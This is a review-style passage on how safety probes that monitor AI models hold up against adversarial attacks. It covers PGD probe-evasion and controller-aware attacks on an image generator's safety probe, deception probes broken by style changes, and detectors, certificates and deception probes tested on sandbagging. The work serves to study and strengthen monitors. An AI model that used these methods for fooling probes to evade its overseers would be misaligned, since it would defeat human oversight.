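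Image generators are another continuous target. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with a grid of random numbers, called a latent, and removes some of the noise at each of a few dozen steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture. Anyone who can modify the latent partway through denoising can perturb it with PGD.

### A safety probe inside an image generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, built a probe that checks for violent, sexual and other unsafe content while the picture is still forming. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the current latent. If *z* is the latent, *n* the predicted noise and *a* a known number between 0 and 1 that rises as the noise is removed, the estimate of the finished latent is

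*ẑ* = (*z* − √(1 − *a*) · *n*) / √*a*

The probe is a small convolutional network that takes *ẑ* as input. Han and Lee trained it to predict the score that two existing image detectors would give the decoded picture. It is less similar to the probes in earlier experiments because it is neither linear nor attached to a hidden layer. But the generator stays frozen, and a white-box attacker can compute gradients through both the generator and the probe.

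Every five steps, another trained network, the controller, uses the probe's score to set how strongly to steer the generator away from unsafe content.

Han and Lee tested the system on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 200 prompts for sexual images. Each generation began with a harmless version of the prompt. Partway through, they switched to the unsafe version and added a PGD perturbation to the latent. The budget was an ℓ2 length of 0.1, and PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01. They tried three objectives:

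- The latent attack made the final picture as unsafe as possible and ignored the probe, so it was an output attack.
- The probe-evasion attack also lowered the probe's scores, so it was a joint attack.
- The controller-aware attack computed its perturbation with the probe and controller running, so it took account of how the system would respond.

The table gives the probe's AUROC and its false-negative rate, which is the share of unsafe cases it missed. Both are measured against labels from the two detectors used to train the probe. The last column gives the share of final pictures that a third detector, which Han and Lee hadn't used in training, classified as unsafe.

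| Condition | AUROC | False-negative rate | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no steering | 0.96 | 4% | not reported |
| No attack, with steering | 0.94 | 6% | not reported |
| Latent attack | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| Probe-evasion attack | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| Controller-aware attack | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

Han and Lee conclude that the probe "stays robust", but the results give only limited support for this. The probe still ranks most cases correctly, though under the controller-aware attack it misses about four times as many unsafe cases as it does with no attack or steering.

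The timing of the attack also matters. In a separate test with the original two detectors, the system produced unsafe pictures for 19% of prompts without an attack, 28% when the switch came early and 48% when it came late. Han and Lee attribute the higher rate for late switches to the few steps left for the controller to correct the picture.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

The budget was probably tiny. At the usual image size for Stable Diffusion v1.5, a latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values with a typical size of about 1, so its length is about 128. If 0.1 is the length of the whole perturbation, as the paper's formula indicates, the attack moved the latent by less than 0.1% of its own length. Han and Lee tested no larger budget, so their results don't show how quickly the probe fails as ε grows.

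They also didn't test the prompt switch alone. Switching from a harmless prompt to an unsafe one halfway through is unusual, and the probe might lose accuracy on such pictures even without a perturbation. If the switch caused most of the drop, PGD had little effect, and the test is weak evidence that the probe is robust to PGD. If PGD caused most of it, a change of less than 0.1% was enough to make the probe miss many more unsafe cases, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the probe is robust.

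The differences between the attacks are easier to interpret because all three used the same budget. The attack that only raised the picture's scores produced a false-negative rate of 9%. Also lowering the probe's scores increased the rate to 13%, and accounting for the controller increased it to 17%. Since each change to the objective increased the rate, a better attack at the same budget might well increase it further.

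Han and Lee also report no restarts, no larger number of steps and no comparison with random noise, all standard ways to check an attack's strength. They don't explain how they computed gradients for the detectors' score. One of the detectors is OpenAI's moderation service, which outsiders can query but can't backpropagate through. If the attack used a substitute for that part of the score, the substitute's quality would affect the result. During training, the controller chose the strength of each correction at random from a learned distribution. If it also did so during the test, PGD would need to average its gradients over many draws.

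The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. In all five rows, AUROC and the false-negative rate add up to exactly 1, which their definitions don't require. This would happen if Han and Lee had calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions and the probe's false-positive and false-negative rates were equal. The false-positive rate would then be 17% under the strongest attack. They don't report that rate, so readers can't tell from the table how useful the probe would be as a monitor.

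An error in the opposite direction is also possible. The attack tried to raise the scores of the two detectors that define which cases are unsafe, so it might have made them detect nudity in a harmless picture. The table would then count a correct low score from the probe as a miss. People could check for this by looking at the pictures.

An attacker who can edit latents is probably running the generator on their own computer and could turn the probe off. The experiment is still useful as a stress test. It shows that testing the probe only with attacks that ignore it underestimates how much the probe can be fooled. Han and Lee acknowledge that robustness to other kinds of attack remains an open question.

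### A change of writing style

A researcher judging an optimised attack on a language-model probe needs to know how the probe reacts to unoptimised changes. Kumar tested this with probes for deception on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open language models. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to answer falsely. Kumar then trained a linear probe on the last token of the answer to distinguish the two sets of answers. On new answers of the same kind, AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

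Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a formal academic, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses in each. Without retraining, the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49 for 27 billion. With samples of this size, a probe with no predictive power would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56, so the probe on the largest model performed essentially at chance.

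Next, Kumar retrained the probes on the 4-billion and 27-billion models with four of the styles added to the training data, and tested them on the other four. Average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow. But the retrained probe on the 27-billion model also read a different layer, and the change of layer seems to have mattered more than the new data:

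| Probe on the 27-billion model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, original training data | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, original training data | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, with four styles added | 0.983 |

If nothing else changed between the experiments, moving from layer 27 to layer 34 accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the original probe's average on the same four styles also differs between the two experiments (0.78 and 0.92), and Kumar does not explain why.

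The choice of layer could also explain why the largest model looked the most fragile. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully. The best-performing probe, on the 4-billion-parameter model, read a layer 97% of the way through the network, while the probes on the two larger models read layers less than halfway through. Testing all four models at several depths would separate the effect of size from that of depth.

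It is also unclear what the probes detected. Of the supposedly deceptive answers, 29% to 41% were correct despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these answers as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. They may therefore have detected the instruction, or an intention to follow it, rather than a false answer.

The main lesson for attack studies is that they need a baseline that accounts for changes in style. If an optimised text lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.60 but also reads quite differently from the original, a change of style alone might have the same effect, as it did here. Researchers should compare the optimised text with texts that someone rewrote to a similar extent without trying to fool the probe. These texts serve the same purpose as random noise of equal size in image studies.

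AUROC also doesn't measure all of the damage. Kumar calculated it within each style, comparing deceptive pirate answers only with honest pirate answers. If the pirate style raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could start flagging honest answers. The high AUROC after retraining doesn't rule out these false alarms.

### Ordinary typing errors

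David and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish malicious from harmless messages, using about 168,000 messages from 29 public datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 small typing errors per message, mostly near the end. For a linear probe on the last token, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. This means the share of malicious messages that the probe missed rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. The errors made malicious messages look harmless more often than they made harmless messages look malicious.

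The effect depended on where the errors were and how the probe combined tokens. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | A few errors near the end | Errors throughout the message |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |

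The best probe in one test was the worst in the other. Averaging over many tokens dilutes a few errors, but it doesn't help when about half of the words contain one. The last column is a stress test and doesn't represent normal typing. With that many errors, the language model's responses also changed more often, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in how the model processed the text.

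Given these results, claims about optimised text need stronger evidence. An attack that changes three tokens and lowers recall by 12 points may be no more effective than accidental typos. The comparison must use the same probe, because a 12-point drop would be unusually large for the probe that averages over all tokens.

### Rounding errors

A probe's score for the same text can change with the batch size, which is the number of texts a graphics processor handles together. A different batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round after each operation. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 twice to 1.00 gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

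Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much batch size and numerical precision affect probes' decisions. The study ran three open language models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and with three number formats of different precision. It compared the decisions of 768 linear and nonlinear probes on the same examples in different runs. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or legitimate.

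The table separates examples where both runs generated the same text from those where rounding changed a word and the texts diverged. Khatri checked only four positions, so a few texts in the "same" column may have differed briefly between them.

| Token the probe reads | Decisions that changed, all examples | Same text | Diverged text | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 1.000 |
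| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.990 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.978 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.961 |

Rounding hardly ever changed a decision directly, but in about a fifth of the examples it changed which word the model generated, and the probe then read a different text. At the 20th token, 2.76% of decisions had changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out.

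An attack study can use these figures as a noise floor. If an attack on a prompt flips 3% of decisions, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause, but on the 20th generated token, two ordinary runs could differ by nearly as much. The direction of the flips helps to distinguish an attack from rounding. In Khatri's data, 6,671 decisions at that token moved from one class to the other and 6,813 moved the other way, whereas an attack designed to hide harmful content should mostly move decisions from "harmful" to "harmless".

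A probe's tolerance of rounding error is not evidence that it can withstand adversarial attacks. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved prompt activations by roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, depending on the model. Probes still worked well, but those changes weren't chosen to affect them. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers. If rounding noise were spread evenly over them, a change of the same length in the direction of the probe's weights would move its score about 64 times as far as the noise typically does.

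Relative to the vector it altered, Han and Lee's perturbation was several times smaller than the rounding noise measured in these language models. This comparison is only about size, because the networks differ and PGD optimizes the direction of its perturbation. Still, it is a good reason to repeat the image-generator test with larger budgets.

Khatri's noise floor may be too low for safety probes. Film reviews and spam are fairly easy to classify, and Khatri expects probes on harder tasks with strict false-positive limits to be more sensitive. Commercial systems may also use larger batches. Researchers should therefore repeat the unattacked run on their own system and count how many decisions change.

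### Tests that are missing

The most obvious gap in the published literature seems to be a thorough PGD test of a safety probe on a vision-language model, although such tests may exist under other names. These models accept images, which PGD can alter directly, so the attack needs no workaround for text. A study could train a probe to detect harmful requests, then compare attacks on the model's output, on the probe, and on both together, using the same checks and baselines as other probe attacks.

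For text, no study has compared optimised and ordinary edits on the same probe. Such a comparison should change the same number of tokens with both kinds of edit, and have people judge whether the meaning survived without knowing which edits were optimised. It should also include style changes, typing errors and repeated runs. Existing studies test each of these separately, with different models, concepts and metrics, so nobody can tell how much optimisation adds to an edit's effect on a probe.

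The next study of image generators should test the prompt switch alone, the perturbation alone and both together to separate their effects. It should also test a linear probe on the generator's hidden activations, because Han and Lee's results are for a nonlinear probe that takes an estimate of the finished latent as input.

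## Making probes harder to fool and using them to detect attacks

To first order, the largest change a small perturbation can make to a linear probe's score depends on *J*ᵀ*w*. A defender can retrain the probe, which changes *w*, or retrain or replace the backbone, which changes *J*. Retraining the probe takes much less compute, but it helps little if small input changes move the activation a long way in every direction that carries the concept. The defender can also leave the probe and backbone unchanged and add a detector that rejects attacked inputs.

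### What retraining the probe can achieve

Adversarial training fits a model to attacked versions of its training examples. For a probe with labels *y* = 1 (concept present) and *y* = −1 (absent), the objective is

min over *w*, *b* of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of log(1 + exp(−*y* · *s*(*x* + δ))) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best perturbation for the current probe, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD. The usual reason for choosing PGD, given in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), is that it reliably finds points with a high loss.

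If the backbone is linear, the inner maximum has the exact solution derived earlier, where an attack with an ℓ2 budget reduces the margin by ε‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂. Adversarial training therefore turns *w* away from directions in which small input changes move the activation a lot, as long as other directions also encode the concept.

Suppose that, in the three-input network from earlier, one input has the concept, another lacks it, and their activations differ by (0.6, 0.2). A probe with weights (3, 1), parallel to that difference, and a boundary halfway between the two activations classifies both inputs correctly up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.163. The best possible weights, (7, 9), raise that limit by about a third, to 0.219, because they rely more on the direction that is harder to move.

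At a budget of 0.219, the attacker can move both inputs to the same activation, so any probe, linear or not, must give them the same answer. Further training of the probe therefore can't improve the result, and only a change to the backbone would help.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* describes a general version of this limit, due to Bhagoji and colleagues. They measure the smallest perturbation that gives two inputs identical features, and relate it to the best robust accuracy of any classifier that uses those features. If no two inputs ever produce the same activation in a wide layer, the layer counts as perfectly robust under this measure, because a sufficiently flexible network above it could undo a bad representation. A linear probe lacks that flexibility, so it may fail under much smaller perturbations than the measure suggests.

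In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) also associate adversarial vulnerability with a network's early layers, which extract simple features. They retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet image classifiers on ordinary or attacked images, and retraining only the high-level layers did not make the networks robust. A linear probe has less freedom than several retrained layers, so it should be even less able to compensate for vulnerability in the early layers.

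*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, 2024) provides a theoretical exception for problems in which the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input. If these directions are statistically independent of all the others, a network can learn its features in the ordinary way, and robustly tuning a linear readout on top is enough. Natural images are unlikely to meet this condition because many fragile patterns in them also predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in their experiment with relabelled dogs and cats.

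### Robust readouts from ordinary backbones

*Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, builds probes on the layers of networks trained by standard methods. It sets the probes' parameters directly from the training data, attacked versions of that data, or both. According to the abstract, these probes can be significantly more robust than the base network, although both start from the same activations.

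The claim depends on what the attacks targeted, which is unclear from the abstract. The abstract defines adversarial perturbations as attempts to make a deep network misclassify an input, which would fit attacks computed only through the base network. But it also mentions whether predictions from the activations can be robust to perturbations "directed at them", which might mean attacks on the probes. If the attacks were computed only through the base network, the result is close to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that intermediate probes keep most of their accuracy under an output attack and lose all of it when an attack targets them. If the attacks were computed through the probes and the probes stayed accurate, the result would be new evidence that an ordinary backbone contains robust information that its own final layers don't use. Until the target is clear, the paper is weak evidence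 that such probes resist a white-box attacker.

In the TU Wien thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) tested whether several readouts together do better than one. Jabary combined linear probes on intermediate ResNet layers into an ensemble and added noise inspired by natural image corruption during training. The experiments used the code published with the CrossMax defence, whose measured accuracy fell sharply under stronger attacks. Jabary calls the architecture promising but concludes that "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training, remains out of reach.

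### Probes on adversarially trained backbones

To make the backbone more robust, researchers train its weights with the same min-max objective, usually using the loss for its classification task. The probe is trained later and may read a concept that this training didn't target, so it isn't obvious that the probe also becomes harder to fool.

Early work on reusing adversarially trained networks was encouraging. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that these networks' representations are approximately invertible, so an image can be roughly recovered from its activation. This should make it harder to copy another image's activation with an invisible change, since images with matching activations would tend to look alike. In 2020, Shafahi and colleagues reported that new classifiers trained on a robust network's features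 inherit much of its robustness. Salman and colleagues found in the same year that robust ImageNet networks often transfer better to other tasks than standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself, but they compared accuracy on ordinary images rather than robustness to attacks.

One reason probes inherit robustness from adversarially trained networks is that attacks change those networks' activations less. Cianfarani and colleagues saw this in classifiers trained with labels, and *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) extends the finding to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by matching different views of an image. With either training method, clean and attacked images had similar representations in adversarially trained networks and quite different ones in standard networks.

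A small shift in the activation can still do harm. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that adversarially trained models resist input perturbations but remain highly susceptible to small perturbations applied directly to their hidden layers. Training had reduced *J* for the layers below the perturbed one, but the layers above it still reacted strongly to small changes. A probe whose ‖*w*‖₂ is large relative to its scores could have the same weakness.

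The best evidence on readouts comes from neuroscience. Researchers who model the visual system often freeze an image network and train a linear readout to predict how strongly a brain region responds to a picture. This readout is effectively a linear probe with a continuous target. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used ridge regression to build such readouts on 14 pretrained networks. The targets were four people's brain-scan responses to 1,000 images, in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes.

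The networks performed almost equally well on unaltered images, where the variance of their prediction scores, after normalisation, was only 0.001. McNeal and Ratan Murty then attacked each readout with gradients computed through both the readout and the backbone, which makes these probe attacks. They defined sensitivity as the largest change in the predicted response they could produce within an ℓ2 budget, and ran one attack to raise each response and another to lower it.

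Sensitivity differed far more between networks than accuracy did when perturbations had a budget of 5, a size that a pilot study suggested people could not see. That budget averages about 3/255 per value if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 224 by 224 pixels. Shuffled noise of the same size did little, so the perturbation's direction caused the effect. In one example, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of a face region well outside its usual range.

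Readouts on adversarially trained networks predicted the brain responses about as well as readouts on standard networks but were much more stable under attack. The adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s that differed in how strongly they had been trained against attacks, so architecture can't explain the differences among them. Their training didn't involve brain responses, which suggests that an adversarially trained network can protect a readout for a new concept. Differences among the standard networks are harder to interpret because each had its own architecture and its own best layer. The attacks used only five gradient steps at this budget, so they give lower limits on sensitivity, and stronger attacks might narrow the gap in stability between the two groups.

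If two probes have the same clean accuracy, that figure is almost useless for predicting which one an attacker could fool more easily, so anyone choosing between them should test both against attacks.

### Self-supervised encoders

Many current image encoders learn without labels, and researchers commonly evaluate them by training a linear classifier on their frozen activations. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features*, report that the features of contrastive encoders resist adversarial perturbations better than those of supervised networks. This would make contrastive encoders a good basis for probes, since they would offer some robustness without adversarial training.

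Such encoders are difficult to compare, as Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy explain in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, published with a 2025 conference paper. They examine nine encoders, including DINO, SimCLR and MAE, on image classification, transfer to new datasets, segmentation and object detection. DINOv2 was trained on more than 140 million images, far more than the others, and its smaller versions were trained to imitate the largest one. MAE does poorly with a purely linear readout, so its developers also retrain part of the encoder. This changes *J* as well as *w*, so the resulting robustness figure no longer describes a probe on a frozen backbone.

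The small size of the attacks also limits what such a comparison can show. Çağatan and colleagues list ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1 for FGSM and PGD. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, so the budgets are presumably in units of 1/255. That would make the larger one an eighth of the usual 8/255. An encoder that does relatively well at this budget may fail as completely as the others at 8/255, where standard networks usually have almost no accuracy left.

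### A guarantee for a single probe

Attacks can show only that a probe fails. To prove that no perturbation below a certain size can flip its decision, one needs a limit on how fast the backbone's activation can change. A function *h* is *L*-Lipschitz if

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖₂ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖₂ for all *x* and *x*′

The certificate for a linear probe follows in two steps. A perturbation δ changes the score by *w* · (*h*(*x* + δ) − *h*(*x*)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most ‖*w*‖₂ times the distance the activation has moved, which is itself at most *L*‖δ‖₂. A flip requires a change of at least |*s*|, so no perturbation shorter than

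|*s*| / (*L*‖*w*‖₂)

can flip the decision. The formula resembles the earlier estimate |*s*|/‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂, but that estimate assumes the gradient stays constant, whereas this one holds for any network as long as *L* is valid.

In the three-input network, the largest eigenvalue of *AA*ᵀ is 6.25, so *L*, its square root, is 2.5. The probe with weights (2, −1) has a score of 0.35 and a weight vector of length 2.24. Its certificate is 0.35/(2.5 × 2.24), or 0.063, which equals the true distance to the boundary. The second probe, with weights (1, 2), has a score of 0.55 and a certificate of 0.098, but the true distance to its boundary is 0.22. The certificate is smaller than the true distance because *L* is set by the direction in which inputs move the activation most, and this probe reads the perpendicular direction.

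The bound is much looser for deep networks. No one can compute the exact *L* of a large network, so people usually multiply upper limits on the constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the two rules needed for a residual network. The constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of their sum is at most the sum of their constants. A residual block adds a correction to its input, so if the correction has a constant of 0.5, the block's constant is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

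The product is 1.5¹⁶, or about 660, for the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, and about 640 million for the 50 blocks of a ResNet-152. A probe for which |*s*|/‖*w*‖₂ is 5 would have a certificate of 0.0076 on the ResNet-50, equivalent to changing a single colour value by about two pixel levels. On the ResNet-152, its certificate would be eight billionths. By comparison, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

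The probe on the deeper network may be robust to much larger changes. The product is accurate only if the output of every block points in the direction that the next block stretches most, which may not be possible. It also covers every input, although many ReLU units are off near any particular one. Even the constants for single operations have been too high. Luo and colleagues show that softmax, which attention layers use to compute their weights, has a constant of 1/2, while some earlier papers used 1.

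Randomised smoothing does not require *L*. The operator adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the backbone and probe on each, and reports the majority decision. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the majority decision with probability at least *p*, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, this bound is 0.58.

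The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original probe's decision, and it has a statistical error because the operator estimates *p* from a sample. A probe normally adds little computation, but smoothing requires hundreds of extra passes through the backbone for each input. The probe must also remain accurate on noisy inputs, or there will be no clear majority to certify.

### Probes trained to detect attacks

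A defender can also train a probe to detect the attack itself. Perturbations leave traces, some of which people can see. Jabary cites a study in which people identified adversarial images with small perturbation budgets 85.4% of the time. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues trained a small network on a classifier's intermediate activations to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. *Probing for Artifacts* later extended the idea to every activation in an ImageNet model at once and trained the detector on several kinds of attack.

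Other detectors use statistics instead of a trained probe. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) reported that adversarial texts from three families of attack produced an unusual Jacobian at the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT, with an abnormally high ratio of its largest singular value to a small one. The effect did not appear in layers 1 to 9 or in a BERT that had not been fine-tuned. Poupart and colleagues suggested detecting attacks by looking for disagreement between early and late concept probes.

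These signals came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A white-box attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and search for an input that both produces the wrong answer and avoids detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten early detectors, mainly by designing new losses. High accuracy on standard FGSM or PGD images therefore doesn't show that a detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

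*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) acknowledges that a straightforward probe on the last layers can detect attacks but offers insufficient protection, because an attacker can add the probe's output to the attack objective or try inputs offline until one gets through. The paper instead uses random sparse linear readouts as detectors, each using only some of the units. Randomness can help if the operator draws new readouts for each input, since the attacker then can't know which ones to fool. But an attacker who can train similar readouts could average the gradient over many of them, as in attacks on other randomised defences. If most readouts respond to the same trace of an attack, removing that trace would fool those readouts.

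### Why reliable detection is hard

Tramèr showed in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems, at least if computing time is unlimited. Detection seems easier because the detector doesn't need to know the right answer. But suppose a classifier and detector together accept a given image and classify it correctly, and either reject or correctly classify every version of it within a distance ε. One can then build a classifier that is robust on that image up to ε/2 and never rejects anything.

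The new classifier receives an altered image at most ε/2 from the original. It searches within ε/2 of the altered image for a point that the detector accepts, then returns the old classifier's label for that point. The search must succeed because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the old classifier correctly labels accepted points within that distance.

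A detector that achieved this for 85% of images at 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. If that is far above what anyone has achieved, the claim about the detector needs close scrutiny. The claim could still be true, because the search would take an impractical amount of computation and researchers have looked mainly for classifiers that run fast.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to go the other way and turn a guarantee for a classifier into a practical detector. Let *q* be the classifier's margin, its highest class score minus the second highest. Suppose a perturbation of length at most ε changes the answer from "dog" to "car". The dog score originally exceeded the car score by at least *q*(*x*), and the car score now exceeds the dog score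 by at least *q*(*x*′). The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least the sum of these margins. In an *L*-Lipschitz classifier it can change by at most √2*L*ε, so

*q*(*x*′) ≤ √2*L*ε − *q*(*x*)

A successful attack within the budget always leaves a small margin. The detector has no access to *q*(*x*), but *q*(*x*) can't be negative, so rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2*L*ε catches all such attacks, however the attacker found them.

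The same argument works for a linear probe, with *L*‖*w*‖₂ in place of √2*L*. In the three-input network with ε = 0.08, the operator would refuse to decide on any score between −0.447 and 0.447. An attacker can lower the score of 0.35 only to about −0.10, which is still in that range, so the attack can't succeed. But the operator would also refuse to decide on the unaltered input.

In real networks, the rule rejects many clean images. On SortNet, an architecture designed to have *L* = 1, it rejected all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, but also 31.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and 95% at 1.0. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that an older rule, which rejects an input if its certified radius is below ε, rejected 59% of clean images at 0.3. With the same constant, however, that radius is *q*/(√2*L*) and the two rules are identical, so the improvement must come from a difference in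 how the radii were calculated, not from the new inequality.

### Rejecting inputs that are easy to flip

For ordinary networks, whose *L* is unknown, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step gradient attack on the input *z* it has received, staying within ε of it, and gets a second point *z*′. With both margins measured for the class predicted at *z*, the estimate is

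*L*′ = (*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′)) / (√2 · max(‖*z* − *z*′‖₂, ε))

The detector rejects *z* if *q*(*z*) + *q*(*z*′) ≤ √2*L*′ε. Because the search never goes farther than ε, the maximum in the denominator of *L*′ is always ε, and the right-hand side becomes *q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′). The condition therefore holds exactly when *q*(*z*′) ≤ 0, which means the detector rejects an input if the detector's own attack can change the prediction.

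This explains why it catches nearly every attack. If an attacker has moved a dog picture by at most ε to make the classifier answer "car", the original picture lies within ε of the altered one, so there is always a nearby point with a different answer. The detector also raises false alarms because it rejects any clean image on which the search can fool the classifier, so its false-positive rate is the search's success rate on clean images. The table gives this rate for the simpler detector on networks trained in the ordinary way.

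| ℓ2 budget | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |

The detector caught all the attacks on VGG16 and at least 97% of those on the other two networks. But even the largest attack budget was less than a third of the ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. At that largest budget, the detector already rejected most clean CIFAR-10 images.

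Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say this detector both rejected and formally certified 63% to 83% of the attacks on VGG16. Those attacks meet a condition under which the estimate *L*′ is large enough for the proof. The condition involves the original image and its distance from the altered one, so a researcher who made the attack can check it afterwards, but an operator who receives an unknown image can't. Only the version of the detector with a known global *L* gives the operator a guarantee in advance.

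They also tested an adaptive attack that makes the margin of the wrong class as large as possible. After detection, it succeeded on none of the CIFAR-10 images and on at most 2.8% of the ImageNet images. This attack makes sense against a rule about margins, but the simpler detector in effect runs a search, so a more direct attack would look for a wrong answer from which that search fails to return to the correct one. The earlier ReLU example contained such a point, where the gradient was zero in the direction that mattered. A defender can respond with a longer search, which takes more time and rejects more clean inputs.

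The new detectors did better than randomised smoothing partly because of the settings used in the comparison. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues turned smoothing into a detector that rejects inputs with a certified radius below ε, using σ = 0.25 and 512 noisy copies. At ε = 1, it rejected every clean ImageNet image. Certifying that radius requires *p* to exceed 0.99997, which 512 copies can't establish even if the model classifies them all the same way. The new detectors' speed advantage is more convincing. On the same processor, the simpler one took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image, while smoothing took 3.76.

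Adversarial training reduced the false alarms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained VGG16 on PGD images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At that budget, a second version of their detector then rejected 32.2% of clean images, down from 93.6%, while still catching at least 99% of attacks. The same detector rejected fewer clean images with the adversarially trained network because a small perturbation could change that network's prediction on fewer of them.

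## What the results mean for using probes as safety tools

A probe that PGD can easily fool may still be useful, because few users of the monitored model can run PGD against it. How much the attack results matter depends on what the probe is used for and what an attacker can access.

### Who might try to fool the probe

A researcher who uses a probe to study what a model represents usually faces no attacker, so the bigger risk is that the probe has learned a quirk of its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on examples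 from the tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these kinds of deception.

Yoo and Skapars then restricted the original probe to 19 directions of variation that a language model had judged likely to generalise. This raised the weaker insider-trading result to 0.881 but the sandbagging result only to 0.662. A researcher who took a low score on the sandbagging test as evidence of honesty could be wrong even if nobody had tried to fool the probe. Results on new datasets therefore matter more than results under PGD when a probe is used to judge honesty.

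Most users of a deployed model aren't attackers, but their inputs vary much more than a training set does. An operator who monitors ordinary traffic needs to know how the probe handles long documents, multi-turn conversations and typing errors like those David and colleagues tested, and what happens when the model changes.

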